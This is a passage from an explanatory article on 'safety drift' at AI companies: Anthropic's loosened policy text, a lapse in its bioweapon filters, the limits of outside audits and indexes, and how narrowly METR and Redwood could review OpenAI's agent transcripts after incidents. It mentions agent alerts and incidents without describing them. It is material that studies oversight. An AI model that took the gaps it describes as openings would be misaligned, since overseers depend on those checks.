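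Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the best example of a company loosening its text while keeping its practice. Williams and Freund emphasise that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. Those protections did have a gap when version 3.0 came out, because the bioweapon filters were still off for contractor chats, but the lapse had begun months earlier and the revision did not cause it.

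Anthropic's policy includes ways to catch such lapses. Each year, an outside party must review whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and since early 2026 they have also been able to make informal inquiries. Anthropic's policy page, as updated in late May 2026, describes these reporting rules but gives no results from an outside review, and its only list of shortfalls is from 2024. A procedural review can show whether a report came out on time, but it might well miss a filter that covers fewer conversations than it should.

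### What outsiders cannot see

Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores for twelve safety frameworks may not reflect what the companies do. A developer may have careful internal practices that it writes little about, or it may publish detailed promises and ignore them. Outsiders can't tell which without independent audits. Even a company that keeps its promise to hire an auditor could choose one with too little expertise or independence.

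The AI Safety Index has the same problem. According to Axios, its reviewers worked largely from public documents and a voluntary survey, which five of the nine companies completed. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not respond, and the practice of several of them was hard to judge from outside.

Three kinds of internal record would be much more useful for detecting drift:

| Record | Pattern that would suggest drift | Closest public evidence |
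|---|---|---|
| Testing time for each release | Tests get shorter while models become more capable | Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 |
| Exceptions and interpretations | Staff approve the same exception repeatedly, with less discussion each time | OpenAI's reading of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Near misses and dismissed alerts | Alerts become more common but stop work less often | OpenAI's alert of 27 June; Anthropic's dismissed flags |

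Detecting drift in any of these practices requires a series of observations over time. A two-week test could be thorough for a minor update and reckless for a new frontier model, and one dismissed alert is weak evidence of how the next will be handled. The public examples are mostly single observations, which companies disclosed after something had gone wrong.

Vaughan had the series, because the inquiry into *Challenger* opened NASA's files. Without them, she would probably have kept her original theory of misconduct.

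Outside investigators have had narrower access to AI companies. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' activity and let them speak to staff. But Forlini reports that it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This left out the team's observations in May, the alert in June and the decision to resume testing in early July, which matter most to a theory of drift. OpenAI covered those weeks in its own report.

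In September, Anthropic agreed to broader terms, announcing that METR would investigate its test incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation could reveal whether staff had missed earlier signs, but it covers particular incidents, not how the company has applied its policy since 2023.

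Public authorities may eventually learn more. In August 2026, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and according to Axios, other state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents.
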